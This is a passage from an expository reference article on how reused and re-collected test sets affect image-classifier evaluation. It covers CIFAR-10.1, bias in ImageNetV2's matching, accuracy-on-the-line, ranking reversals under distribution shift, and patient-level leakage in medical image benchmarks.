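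### Why reuse did so little harm

Choosing among models by their test scores can mislead only to the extent that the models get different pictures wrong. If two models are both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the test pictures, their scores can differ by at most 2.5 points, so choosing the better one cannot raise the score by more than that.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measured this agreement for 66 ImageNet models, which make 2,145 pairs. If two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made their mistakes independently, they would agree on a share of the pictures equal to

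$$\mu_1\mu_2+(1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

The 66 models were right on 75.6% of the pictures on average. If their errors were independent, two models would both be right or both be wrong on 62% of the pictures, averaged over all pairs, but the actual figure was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the pictures, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Similarity between models also raises the number of models that a test set can support. By the standard calculation, with 50,000 pictures and models of average accuracy, 257,397 models fixed in advance will all score within one point of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Taking into account that the models agree on 85% of the pictures allows about four times as many. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, where the guaranteed number rose about tenfold. Twenty random network designs from an automatic search had an average accuracy of 96.8% there and agreed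 on 97.5% of the pictures, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their mistakes were independent.

These counts are for models that researchers choose before seeing any test scores. The paper also has a guarantee for models chosen based on earlier test scores, but it depends on the similarity among all the models the researchers might have tried, including those they never built. This similarity is hard to check, so the numbers make the lack of overfitting plausible but don't prove it for any particular benchmark.

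### Dividing the old images again

Recht and colleagues made new test sets from the original CIFAR-10 images by splitting them again at random. They divided the 50,000 training images into five class-balanced blocks of 10,000, then used each block once as the test set and trained on the other four plus the original test images. Each model therefore had 50,000 training images, as in the standard split.

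| Model | Original test set | Five new random splits | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5% to 94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.0% to 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2% to 97.4% | 93.0% |

The five VGG scores lie within half a point of each other and about nine points above the score on the new pictures. No random re-split could have revealed that loss, because every re-split draws its test images from the same 60,000, which the same students had picked from the same search results under the same instructions. If $D$ is the source of those images, every re-split has $D'=D$, so the distribution gap is zero by construction. A thousand re-splits would give a very precise average near 93.8%, but it would be no closer to 84.9%.

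The re-splits do give evidence about the adaptivity gap. Their test blocks had previously been training images, so researchers had not been comparing published models on them. If years of competition had fitted the models to the 10,000 official test images, accuracy should have been lower on the other blocks. Instead, each of the three models scored slightly higher on them, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on average. This is also evidence against the uniform overfitting that the argument from diminishing returns could not exclude. The result is limited because only three models were tested, and because researchers often use part of the training images for validation, so those images were not entirely untouched.

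### Three versions of ImageNetV2

If overfitting and chance explain little of the drop, the distribution gap must explain most of it. ImageNetV2 shows how easily a collection procedure can produce such a gap. Besides the matched version, Recht and colleagues made two others from the same Flickr candidates, changing only how they used selection frequency, the share of workers who accept a picture. For one, they drew ten pictures per class at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and for the other, they took the ten with the highest.

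| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Highest | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

People reviewed every version of the new test set to remove wrong labels, and on average workers accepted more than 70% of the pictures in each. Yet top-1 accuracy, averaged over all the models, varied by 14 points between the versions, as much as the range among the networks in the study that came after AlexNet. Choosing clear pictures can therefore produce a test set on which every model does better than on the original ImageNet validation set, while choosing borderline pictures can produce one on which they all do much worse. Recht and colleagues estimate that accuracy could have fallen lower on correctly labelled pictures that more than half of the workers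 accepted.

The pictures in the matched version were slightly clearer than the old ones by selection frequency (0.73 against 0.71), yet models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower on them. Either selection frequency doesn't capture something important about difficulty, or the measurements were misleading.

### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the measurements were misleading. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all workers who would accept it, and the votes of about ten workers give only a rough estimate of that share. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but matching two groups of pictures by these estimates still biases the comparison if one group had lower true selection frequencies on average before matching.

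Suppose, as an invented example, that every picture is either a clear one, which 80% of workers accept, or an unclear one, which 50% accept. Of the old validation pictures, which had already passed ImageNet's selection, 90% are clear, compared with 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. The team asks ten workers about every picture and then pairs old and new pictures that got exactly seven votes. A clear picture gets seven votes about 20% of the time, and an unclear one about 12%.

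| | Old validation pictures | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures in the whole group | 90% | 30% |
| Clear pictures among those with seven votes | 94% | 42% |
| True selection frequency of those with seven votes | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Both groups of pictures have a measured score of 0.7. However, the old pictures with seven votes are mostly clear ones that got slightly fewer votes than they usually would, while more than half of the new ones are unclear pictures that got more votes than they usually would. The "matched" pictures are therefore harder than the ones they replace.

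More workers shrink the bias without removing it. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true selection frequencies of the candidates by a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The old pictures follow a similar curve with more weight on high frequencies. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the new test set turns out to be a mixture. Part of it has the intended frequencies, and the rest has the frequencies of the unfiltered candidates, with a share of

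$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$, that share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

The original team could not have noticed the problem from its averages, because it calculated them from the same votes it had used to choose the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The recorded flips make the chosen coins look two-headed, and only new flips can show that they are fair.

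They collected new votes, with 40 workers for each picture, on all of ImageNetV2 and part of the old validation set. The workers saw old and new pictures mixed together in the same grids. On average, they accepted the old pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. The new set had looked two points clearer than the old one and was in fact about 4.5 points less clear. (Both figures are higher than in the original experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues hired only workers with a good record.)

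Because the bias might have come from the new workers or the new setup, Engstrom and colleagues looked for it in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were the cause. When they matched pictures on five votes and checked the result against the votes they had set aside, the votes used for matching overstated the true frequency by two to three points. When they used the reserved votes to remove poor candidates before matching, models did better on the resulting test set.

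### How much of the ImageNet drop remained

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if the matching had succeeded. They used three increasingly sophisticated methods to weight the new pictures so that clear and unclear ones counted in the same proportions as in the old validation set. Before this adjustment, the average drop in accuracy was 11.7 points.

| Correction | Remaining drop (points) |
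|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Weights from the new 40-worker frequencies | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 |

Forty votes still give a noisy estimate of how often workers select a picture, so the simple weights repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, recalculates the result with one worker's answers left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate what an unlimited number of workers would give. The final method fits one curve for the true selection frequencies in each test set and another for a model's accuracy at each frequency, while accounting for noise in the votes. It gives a remaining drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so about 70% of the original loss came from pictures that were harder than intended.

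Engstrom and colleagues think even the 3.6-point estimate may be too high. Some workers accept almost anything and others very little, which adds noise that their model doesn't include. The old pictures also had to satisfy both the workers who built ImageNet and those who took part in the replication years later, while the new pictures had to satisfy only the later group. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what a "throne" is, the old pictures fit both and will tend to be easier. Any remaining drop could come from a real change of source or from adaptive overfitting, and the researchers can't distinguish the two with their data.

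The correction also weakens the argument from diminishing returns. Before it, each point gained on the old ImageNet pictures went with a gain of 1.13 points on the new ones in their data. After it, the gain was 1.01 ± 0.09 points. That still shows no loss of progress, but the extra gain that seemed to be strong evidence against overfitting has gone, as one would expect if harder pictures had been widening the accuracy gaps between models.

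This does not make the models more robust than Recht and colleagues thought. The pictures in the matched version are correctly labelled and people recognise most of them, yet the best networks of 2018 lost many points when the share of less obvious pictures rose a little. But the old score is a better estimate of accuracy on similar new pictures than it first appeared. For new Flickr pictures as clear as the old ones, ImageNet accuracy was too high by roughly two to five points, which is far less than eleven but more than sampling error can explain.

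### Harder or different pictures on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10.1 has no selection frequencies, because two researchers chose its pictures themselves, so there is no comparable correction. *Harder or Different?* (Lu, Nott and colleagues, 2020) names the two main possibilities in its title. The new pictures may show things or styles that are rare in the training set, in which case a network should be able to distinguish them from the original pictures and should improve if it trains on some of them. Or they may be the same kind of picture but harder, in which case people might find them harder too. Recht and colleagues checked for both and found very little evidence of either.

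To look for a visible difference, researchers trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, using 1,600 of each for training and 400 of each for testing. ResNet-32 and ResNet-110 scored 50.1% and 50.3% when trained from scratch, about what guessing would give. When pretrained on CIFAR-10, they scored 52.9% and 53.1%, and the 95% interval around the best result (49.6% to 56.6%) still includes 50%. Liu and He's network did far better at telling web image collections apart, even at the same image size.

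This shows that the two sets look alike, but it is weaker evidence against a distribution gap than it seems. If a detector knew the correct labels and called a picture new whenever ResNet-110 got it wrong, it would correctly classify 14.8% of the new pictures and 93.5% of the old ones, or 54% overall. So a difference just large enough to cause the whole 8.3-point drop could be almost undetectable in this kind of test, and a result of 53.1%, with an interval that reaches 56.6%, does not rule it out. A training set of 3,200 pictures is also small for learning such a faint distinction.

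The retraining check is also only weak evidence that the new pictures are of the same kind as the old ones. Recht and colleagues added a random half of the new pictures (1,010) to the 50,000 training images, trained a VGG network on the combined set, and tested it on the other half. In two attempts, it scored 85.06% and 85.36%, compared with 84.9% without the extra pictures. A clear difference in kind would be expected to produce a larger gain. But the additions made up only 2% of the training set, and a score on about 1,000 test pictures is uncertain by roughly two points either way. Recht and colleagues also note that the network may have been unable to learn the difference.

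For the human test, nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for the models, about 5% of each test set. They saw 500 old pictures and 115 new ones in random order, so they didn't know which set a picture came from. Their accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% on the old pictures and from 71% to 84% on the new ones. Four students did better on the old pictures and five on the new, and the average for all nine was 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The researchers also found that people could recognise all the new pictures that no model had classified correctly.

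The hardest 5% of the new pictures do not seem to be harder for people than the hardest 5% of the old ones. Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with only 115 new pictures, each student's score is uncertain by about eight points. Averaging over the nine students does not reduce that uncertainty much, because they all saw the same pictures. The comparison would also miss a difference in the number of moderately difficult pictures, such as a dog seen from behind or a ship half hidden by a pier. A few more of those per hundred would be enough to lower a model's score by several points.

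Recht and colleagues' leading explanation is that small differences in human judgement during annotation changed the mix of pictures. The mechanism that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2 could also have affected CIFAR-10.1. If Krizhevsky's students had already taken many of the clearest pictures, two equally careful judges choosing from the remainder would accept more borderline ones. Researchers could test this by showing a mix of old and new CIFAR-10 pictures to many annotators who had no part in choosing either set.

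## Whether the better model stays the better model

When researchers use a benchmark only to rank models, a score that is eight points too high does no harm if the other scores are too high by a similar amount. The order of the models hardly changed on the new test sets. In the 2018 study of CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that the best model stayed first and that none of the top 25 models moved more than four places. DARC, which fell four places, had started within half a point of nine others. On ImageNet, PNASNet dropped from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

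### The fitted lines

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old one, the points lay close to a straight line. In percent, the lines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are

$$a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

The 95% intervals for the slopes run from 1.63 to 1.76 and from 1.07 to 1.19. The lines are easier to read when rewritten for error rates:

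$$e_{\text{new}}=1.69\,e_{\text{old}}+3.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{\text{new}}=1.11\,e_{\text{old}}+9.2$$

A slope above 1 means that each point of accuracy gained on the old pictures corresponds to more than one point on the new ones. Adding Cutout to a Wide ResNet raised its accuracy by about 1 point on the old CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.2 points on the new ones. Adding it to a Shake-Shake network gained only 0.12 points on the old pictures, or 12 pictures out of 10,000, but about 1.5 points on the new ones. That second gain is far more than the line predicts, so some techniques help more on new pictures than the old score suggests.

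The straight lines cannot be exactly right. The CIFAR-10 line predicts that a model with a perfect score on the old test would score only 96.3% on the new pictures, and it predicts 93.6% for PyramidNet, which scored 95.5%. The ImageNet line predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. The true relation bends at the ends, and Recht and colleagues got a better fit by transforming the accuracies before fitting a line.

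### A model of picture difficulty

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a relation. Every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Every classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and gets a picture right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most $z$. A classifier is right half the time when its skill equals the picture's difficulty, and 84% of the time when its skill is one unit higher.

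The classifier's accuracy is the average of $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$ over all the pictures. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $\tau$. Then $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$ is the probability that $Z\le s_j-\tau$, and the average over pictures is the probability that $Z+\tau\le s_j$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so

$$\mathrm{acc}_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

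Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, removes the outer $\Phi$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_j)=\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The probit turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Now take an old test set with parameters $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ and a new one with $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$. Solving the equation for the old set gives $s_j$, and substituting that into the equation for the new set gives

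$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{j,2})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{j,1})+v,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

The skill term has dropped out, and $u$ and $v$ depend only on the pictures, so every classifier lies on the same line. If both sets have the same spread of difficulty, $u$ is 1 and every classifier's transformed score is lower on the new set by the same constant.

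This reference's own calculation tests whether one constant is enough. It subtracts 0.44, a value picked to fit the data, from the transformed CIFAR-10 scores and converts the results back into accuracies.

| Model | Old accuracy | Transformed | After subtracting 0.44 | Predicted new accuracy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 2.14 | 1.70 | 95.6% | 95.5% |
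| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 1.90 | 1.46 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 1.74 | 1.30 | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 1.51 | 1.07 | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 1.06 | 0.62 | 73.3% | 73.1% |

On CIFAR-10, subtracting one constant from the probit of each model's original accuracy reproduces five drops, ranging from 2.9 to 12.5 points, to within 0.7 points. On ImageNet, subtracting 0.34 from the probit predicts the accuracy of PNASNet, ResNet-152, VGG-19, AlexNet and Fisher vectors on the new test set to within about a point.

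The same calculation explains why the slopes differ. If the new pictures subtract a constant $c$ from every transformed score, a small gain in old accuracy at transformed score $x$ becomes a gain on the new pictures that is larger by the factor

$$e^{\,xc-c^2/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 model at 93.5%, each point gained on the original test set corresponds to about 1.8 points on the new one. The factor is about 1.2 for an ImageNet model at 78.3% and 1.0 for AlexNet, at 56.5%. The CIFAR-10 line is steeper mainly because CIFAR-10 models score higher, where the same improvement in skill adds fewer points on easy pictures than on hard ones. Better models can therefore gain more on the new test set without being especially robust. In transformed units, they lose about as much accuracy as the others.

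Recht and colleagues warn that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". The model also assumes what a researcher comparing classifiers wants to find out. It gives each classifier a single skill and treats a picture that is hard for one as hard for all, so the better classifier on one test set must be better on every other. If classifiers had two skills, for example one for daylight photographs and one for infrared, a test set with more infrared pictures could reverse their ranking.

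### How widely the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues checked the pattern on many more kinds of new pictures. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on held-out pictures from its training source and on pictures from another source, and fitted a line to the transformed accuracies. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores on the other source that the line accounts for. An $R^2$ of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

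| Trained on | New test pictures | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002 to 2013 | satellite pictures, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
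| Wildlife cameras | cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

When accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 was plotted against accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, neural networks fell on the same line as older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. Training for longer, changing the hyperparameters or using as little as 1% of the training set changed a model's accuracy, but the model stayed on the same line.

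A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence about the order of two models with close scores. If the models' new scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, an $R^2$ of 0.996 would leave a typical model about 0.6 points from the fitted line. Two models half a point apart on the old test set could easily swap ranks, but two models five points apart almost certainly would not.

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original test data and on the new data did not hold in several of Miller and colleagues' experiments. In Camelyon17, a benchmark where models look for breast cancer in tissue samples, the new data come from a hospital not seen in training. Models that scored 95% on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 test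 pictures, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44 if the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 0.93 if the noise was correlated between pixels in the same way as the pictures.

A simplified mathematical setting explains both the rule and some of its exceptions. Each class is a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the change of source pushes the clouds in a random direction. In so many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a linear classifier relies on, so the push affects all classifiers nearly equally and their transformed accuracies fall near one line. The argument fails if the push depends on the models, or if some models have already learned about it from pretraining data.

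Models with different pretraining can follow different lines. Networks trained only on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 than the CIFAR-10 models did, but they still lost some, which suggests that those pictures are also harder. These differences can affect rankings. The base-size DINOv3 with a trained final layer and the large Perception Encoder used zero-shot were almost level on the original ImageNet pictures, but the Perception Encoder was three points ahead on ImageNetV2. By this reference's own calculation, accuracy fell by about 0.2 in transformed units for the Perception Encoder and about 0.3 for DINOv3.

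### Training the same designs on a very different dataset

ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet closely, and the models tested on it had all been trained on ImageNet, so a stable model ranking there is weak evidence that the ranking would hold on other datasets. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that matches ImageNet in scale but little else, and trained each network design on it from scratch.

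ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each. Software chose the classes from WordNet after removing every noun that belongs to an ImageNet class. It then selected pictures from LAION-5B, a web collection of captioned images, using a language model that had never trained on ImageNet to compare each caption with the class definition. No person checked any label, and the labels are much noisier than ImageNet's as a result. A network told the two datasets apart with 97% accuracy.

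Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, although accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. When they divided every score by AlexNet's and fitted a line between the two datasets, the slope was 1.01 and the correlation was 0.99.

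An experimenter who knows the expected order of the models may keep tuning a disappointing one until it ranks where expected. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the number of tuning runs for every design in advance and widened the search only if a model failed to train. They started with settings that had worked on ImageNet, which may not be the best for ImageNot.

The result applies to designs, which a researcher can retrain, and not to finished models tested on unfamiliar pictures. It also covers ten years of progress, and most of the nine designs are well separated. The evidence is weaker for designs that perform about equally well. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs from scratch on CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. They also cite an earlier study of transfer from ImageNet, in which rankings did not carry over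 cleanly to some small, older datasets.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* also reports that model rankings on ImageNet stay largely the same whether researchers score models on one label, their top five guesses or all plausible labels, even though it cites an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. The size of the differences between models is more sensitive to that choice.

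### When the order reverses

A model that does better on images from the old source is not mathematically guaranteed to do better on images from a new one. For example, a model that detects grass instead of cows has an advantage on old pictures where the cows stand on grass, but does worse on new pictures where they stand on sand.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on the old hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added a method that pushes the retrained layers to rely on different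 features, which produced a wider range of models.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the reversal because of how the models in those studies were chosen. When Teney's group kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared, leaving only a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on the old test but very different accuracy on the new one. They also found reversals, to different extents, in four of the five other datasets they tested. Their review of earlier work includes CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CIFAR pictures on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary test pictures do worse.

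Models with higher accuracy on the old test set can do better on a new test set overall but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models got each new example right. They then used an algorithm to search for large groups of examples on which models with higher old accuracy did worse. The table shows the largest group in which the correlation between old and new accuracy was −0.3 or lower.

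| Task | New source | New examples | Largest reversed group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments (text) | other mixes of groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Breast tissue, tumour or none | another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | another photo dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
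| Wild animals | a camera in another place | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in several art styles | sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new examples but −0.60 in the reversed group, even though that group is more than three quarters of the total. This can happen if the models' accuracies differ much more on the remaining examples. Hypothetically, a better model might lose 2 points on 77% of the X-rays and gain 20 on the other 23%, for an overall gain of about 3 points.

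A search for examples that favour weaker models will always find some, even by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker when the two sets contained different families of network. Randomly chosen groups of examples kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the reversed groups are not just the hardest examples.

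It is harder to say what the examples in a reversed group have in common. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. For the photographs, AI models asked to describe the groups in words gave inconsistent results. A user cannot easily tell whether their own pictures resemble the reversed group. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive trend is often an artifact of pooling different examples, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference they write more cautiously that it "can be an artifact."

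Researchers still disagree about how common such cases are outside the laboratory. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line is common because most test sets of new pictures do not change the shortcuts that models learn. If grass accompanies cows in both sources, a model that detects grass instead of cows looks robust. A later conference version gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a new test set to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and under those conditions the line disappears. An audit of leading datasets found that most still show the line. This work is a good reason not to treat the line as a law, but it does not establish how often users will meet a reversal, because someone who looks for test sets that expose shortcuts will end up with the ones where the order of models is least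 stable.

Label noise can contribute to a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear classifiers that noisy data can produce large errors on a new source when the pictures also have many features irrelevant to the label. Noise alone does not seem to be enough, since the nine designs kept their order on ImageNot, whose labels are very noisy.

### Choosing a model by its old score

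A researcher choosing between two designs for general image recognition can usually trust a random-split benchmark if one design has a clear lead. Models kept their order on new pictures from the same search terms, on new classes with noisy labels and, in the ciFAIR experiments, after near-copies were removed. A lead of a few tenths of a point between two strong models is less reliable, because sampling error and the scatter around the line relating old and new scores are both about that large.

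The original test score is much less useful for choosing between models when they were trained on different data, as DINOv3 and the Perception Encoder were, or when the new images will come from a source where a shortcut the models learned may not hold. A hospital choosing among Camelyon17 models that scored 95% on slides from the original hospitals would learn almost nothing from that score, because their accuracy on its own slides could be anywhere from chance to 95%.

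Testing the candidates on the hospital's own slides would settle the choice, and a few hundred slides could be enough. Suppose that on 10% of the slides one model is right and the other is wrong, and that one model is three percentage points more accurate overall. That lead becomes significant at about 430 labelled slides under a two-sided paired test at the 5% level, which allows for either model being better. The one-sided test that Yadav and Bottou describe needs about 320. These figures assume that the slides are independent, so more would be needed if several came from the same patient.

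## Dividing by patient, place, time or source instead

Few benchmark users can test every candidate model on their own images. Benchmark makers can help by dividing a collection so that the test images resemble the training images less than they would after a random split. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Procedure | What the makers do | What training and test images still share |
|---|---|---|
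| Clean, then split | Search for copies, keep one of each, shuffle the rest | Related shots, websites, labelling rules, and any copies the search missed |
| Group split | Sort related images into groups and put each whole group on one side | Websites and labelling rules |
| Held-out dates, places or cameras | Test only on years, places or devices that are absent from training | Labelling rules, and often the collectors |
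| Hidden second test set | Shuffle into three parts and lock one away for years | Everything a random split shares, but nobody has tuned a model on the hidden part |
| Separate collection | Gather and label the test images anew | Whatever both collections took from the same places |

Krizhevsky removed duplicate images from CIFAR-10 before splitting it, but the copies he missed ended up in both the training and test sets. MNIST avoids a similar overlap between writers because each writer's digits are all in one set.

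### Grouping copies in E-Waste-Bench

Lobandi and colleagues used a group split for their photographs of data-centre hardware. After deleting identical files they had 762,129 images, and they calculated a 64-bit perceptual hash for each one. Their software then went through the images, taking originals before altered copies and larger images before smaller ones. An image without a group became the centre $c$ of a new group and took in every ungrouped image $x$ that satisfied

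$$d_H(h(x),h(c))\le 6$$

where $h$ is the hash and $d_H$ counts the bits that differ. This produced 389,169 groups, the largest with 943 images. About 70% of the groups contain a single image, but those images are only about 36% of the collection, so most images have at least one relative.

Let $g(x)$ be the group of image $x$ and $G_T$ the set of groups that occur in the training set $T$. The leakage rate is the share of images in the test set $S$ that have a group mate in training:

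$$L(T,S)=\frac{\left|\{x\in S: g(x)\in G_T\}\right|}{|S|}$$

It is 0 for the group split by construction and 0.75 for a random split of the images.

The leakage rate of 0 depends on how the software groups images. An earlier version chained its matches: if A matched B and B matched C, all three joined one group. This merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds. Fixed centres prevent such chains, but an image seven bits from a centre must go into another group even if it differs by only one bit from a member of the first. Two very similar images can therefore still end up on opposite sides of the split, and the leakage rate does not include them.

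The team drew its 10,000 test photographs from a pool with one image per group and kept the 10,955 near-duplicates of those photographs out of training.

### What the withheld copies were worth

Lobandi and colleagues then put the withheld copies back into the training set and left the test set unchanged, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 0.37. This produced the gains mentioned earlier, 3.0 percentage points measured against AI-made test labels and less than 0.1 against human ones. Even on the 3,588 test images that had a copy in the training set, accuracy against the human labels rose only from 67.3% to 67.6%.

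The training labels may explain the hardware result. An AI model made them, and its labels matched the human ones on 66% of the test images. A classifier that memorised a copy's label would therefore be right about two times in three, and this classifier was already that accurate without the copy. In CIFAR-10, people checked every label, so a memorised copy almost always gives the right answer. The hardware result is therefore a poor guide to benchmarks with clean labels. It was also measured at a leakage rate of 0.37, about half that of a random split, and the 95% interval around each score is about one point either way.

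### Brain scans from the same patients

Medical image collections often contain many pictures of each person. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* checked for near-duplicates in a widely used public set of brain scans, which models classify as showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. It matched perceptual hashes and then compared pixels, because slices of different brains can have similar hashes. It found that 35.6% of the 1,600 images in the test folder had a near-duplicate in the training folder.

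Only one of the older datasets that went into the collection has patient records. The audit traced 305 test images to that dataset, and 296 of them came from patients who also had scans in the training folder. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in the same collection and found the same overlap for 192. The older dataset has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each, so shuffling by image will put nearly every patient in both the training and test sets.

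Six networks scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the whole test folder. On the 773 images with no known copy or other image of the same patient in the training set, they scored between 90.3% and 91.7%. By this reference's calculation, the network that scored highest on the whole folder made 71 mistakes, 67 of them on those 773 images and four on the other 827.

Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because the 773 images also come from a different mix of sources. The same network was right on 99.7% of images from the dataset with patient records, but on 85.5% of those from another source. At most nine images from the easier dataset can remain in the clean subset.

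The audit's validation results support the same conclusion. The validation set was split from the training folder, with duplicate images and images from the same known patient kept on the same side. The networks still scored 98.3% to 99.4% on it, well above their scores on the leaky test folder. The validation images had the same mix of sources as the training images, unlike those in the test folder. Some patients from the undocumented sources may also have had images on both sides of the split.

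### Random and patient splits compared

Other medical studies report much larger effects. According to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), Yağış and colleagues found that randomly splitting brain scan slices inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% (probably percentage points) on four datasets for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites experiments on retinal scans in which improper splitting raised the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, by up to 0.43.

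These effects are far larger than any that researchers have found in CIFAR-10. Adjacent slices of one brain are nearly identical and always have the same diagnosis, while the signs of early disease can be faint. A network therefore gains much more by recognising the person than a CIFAR-10 network gains by recognising a particular frog it saw in training.

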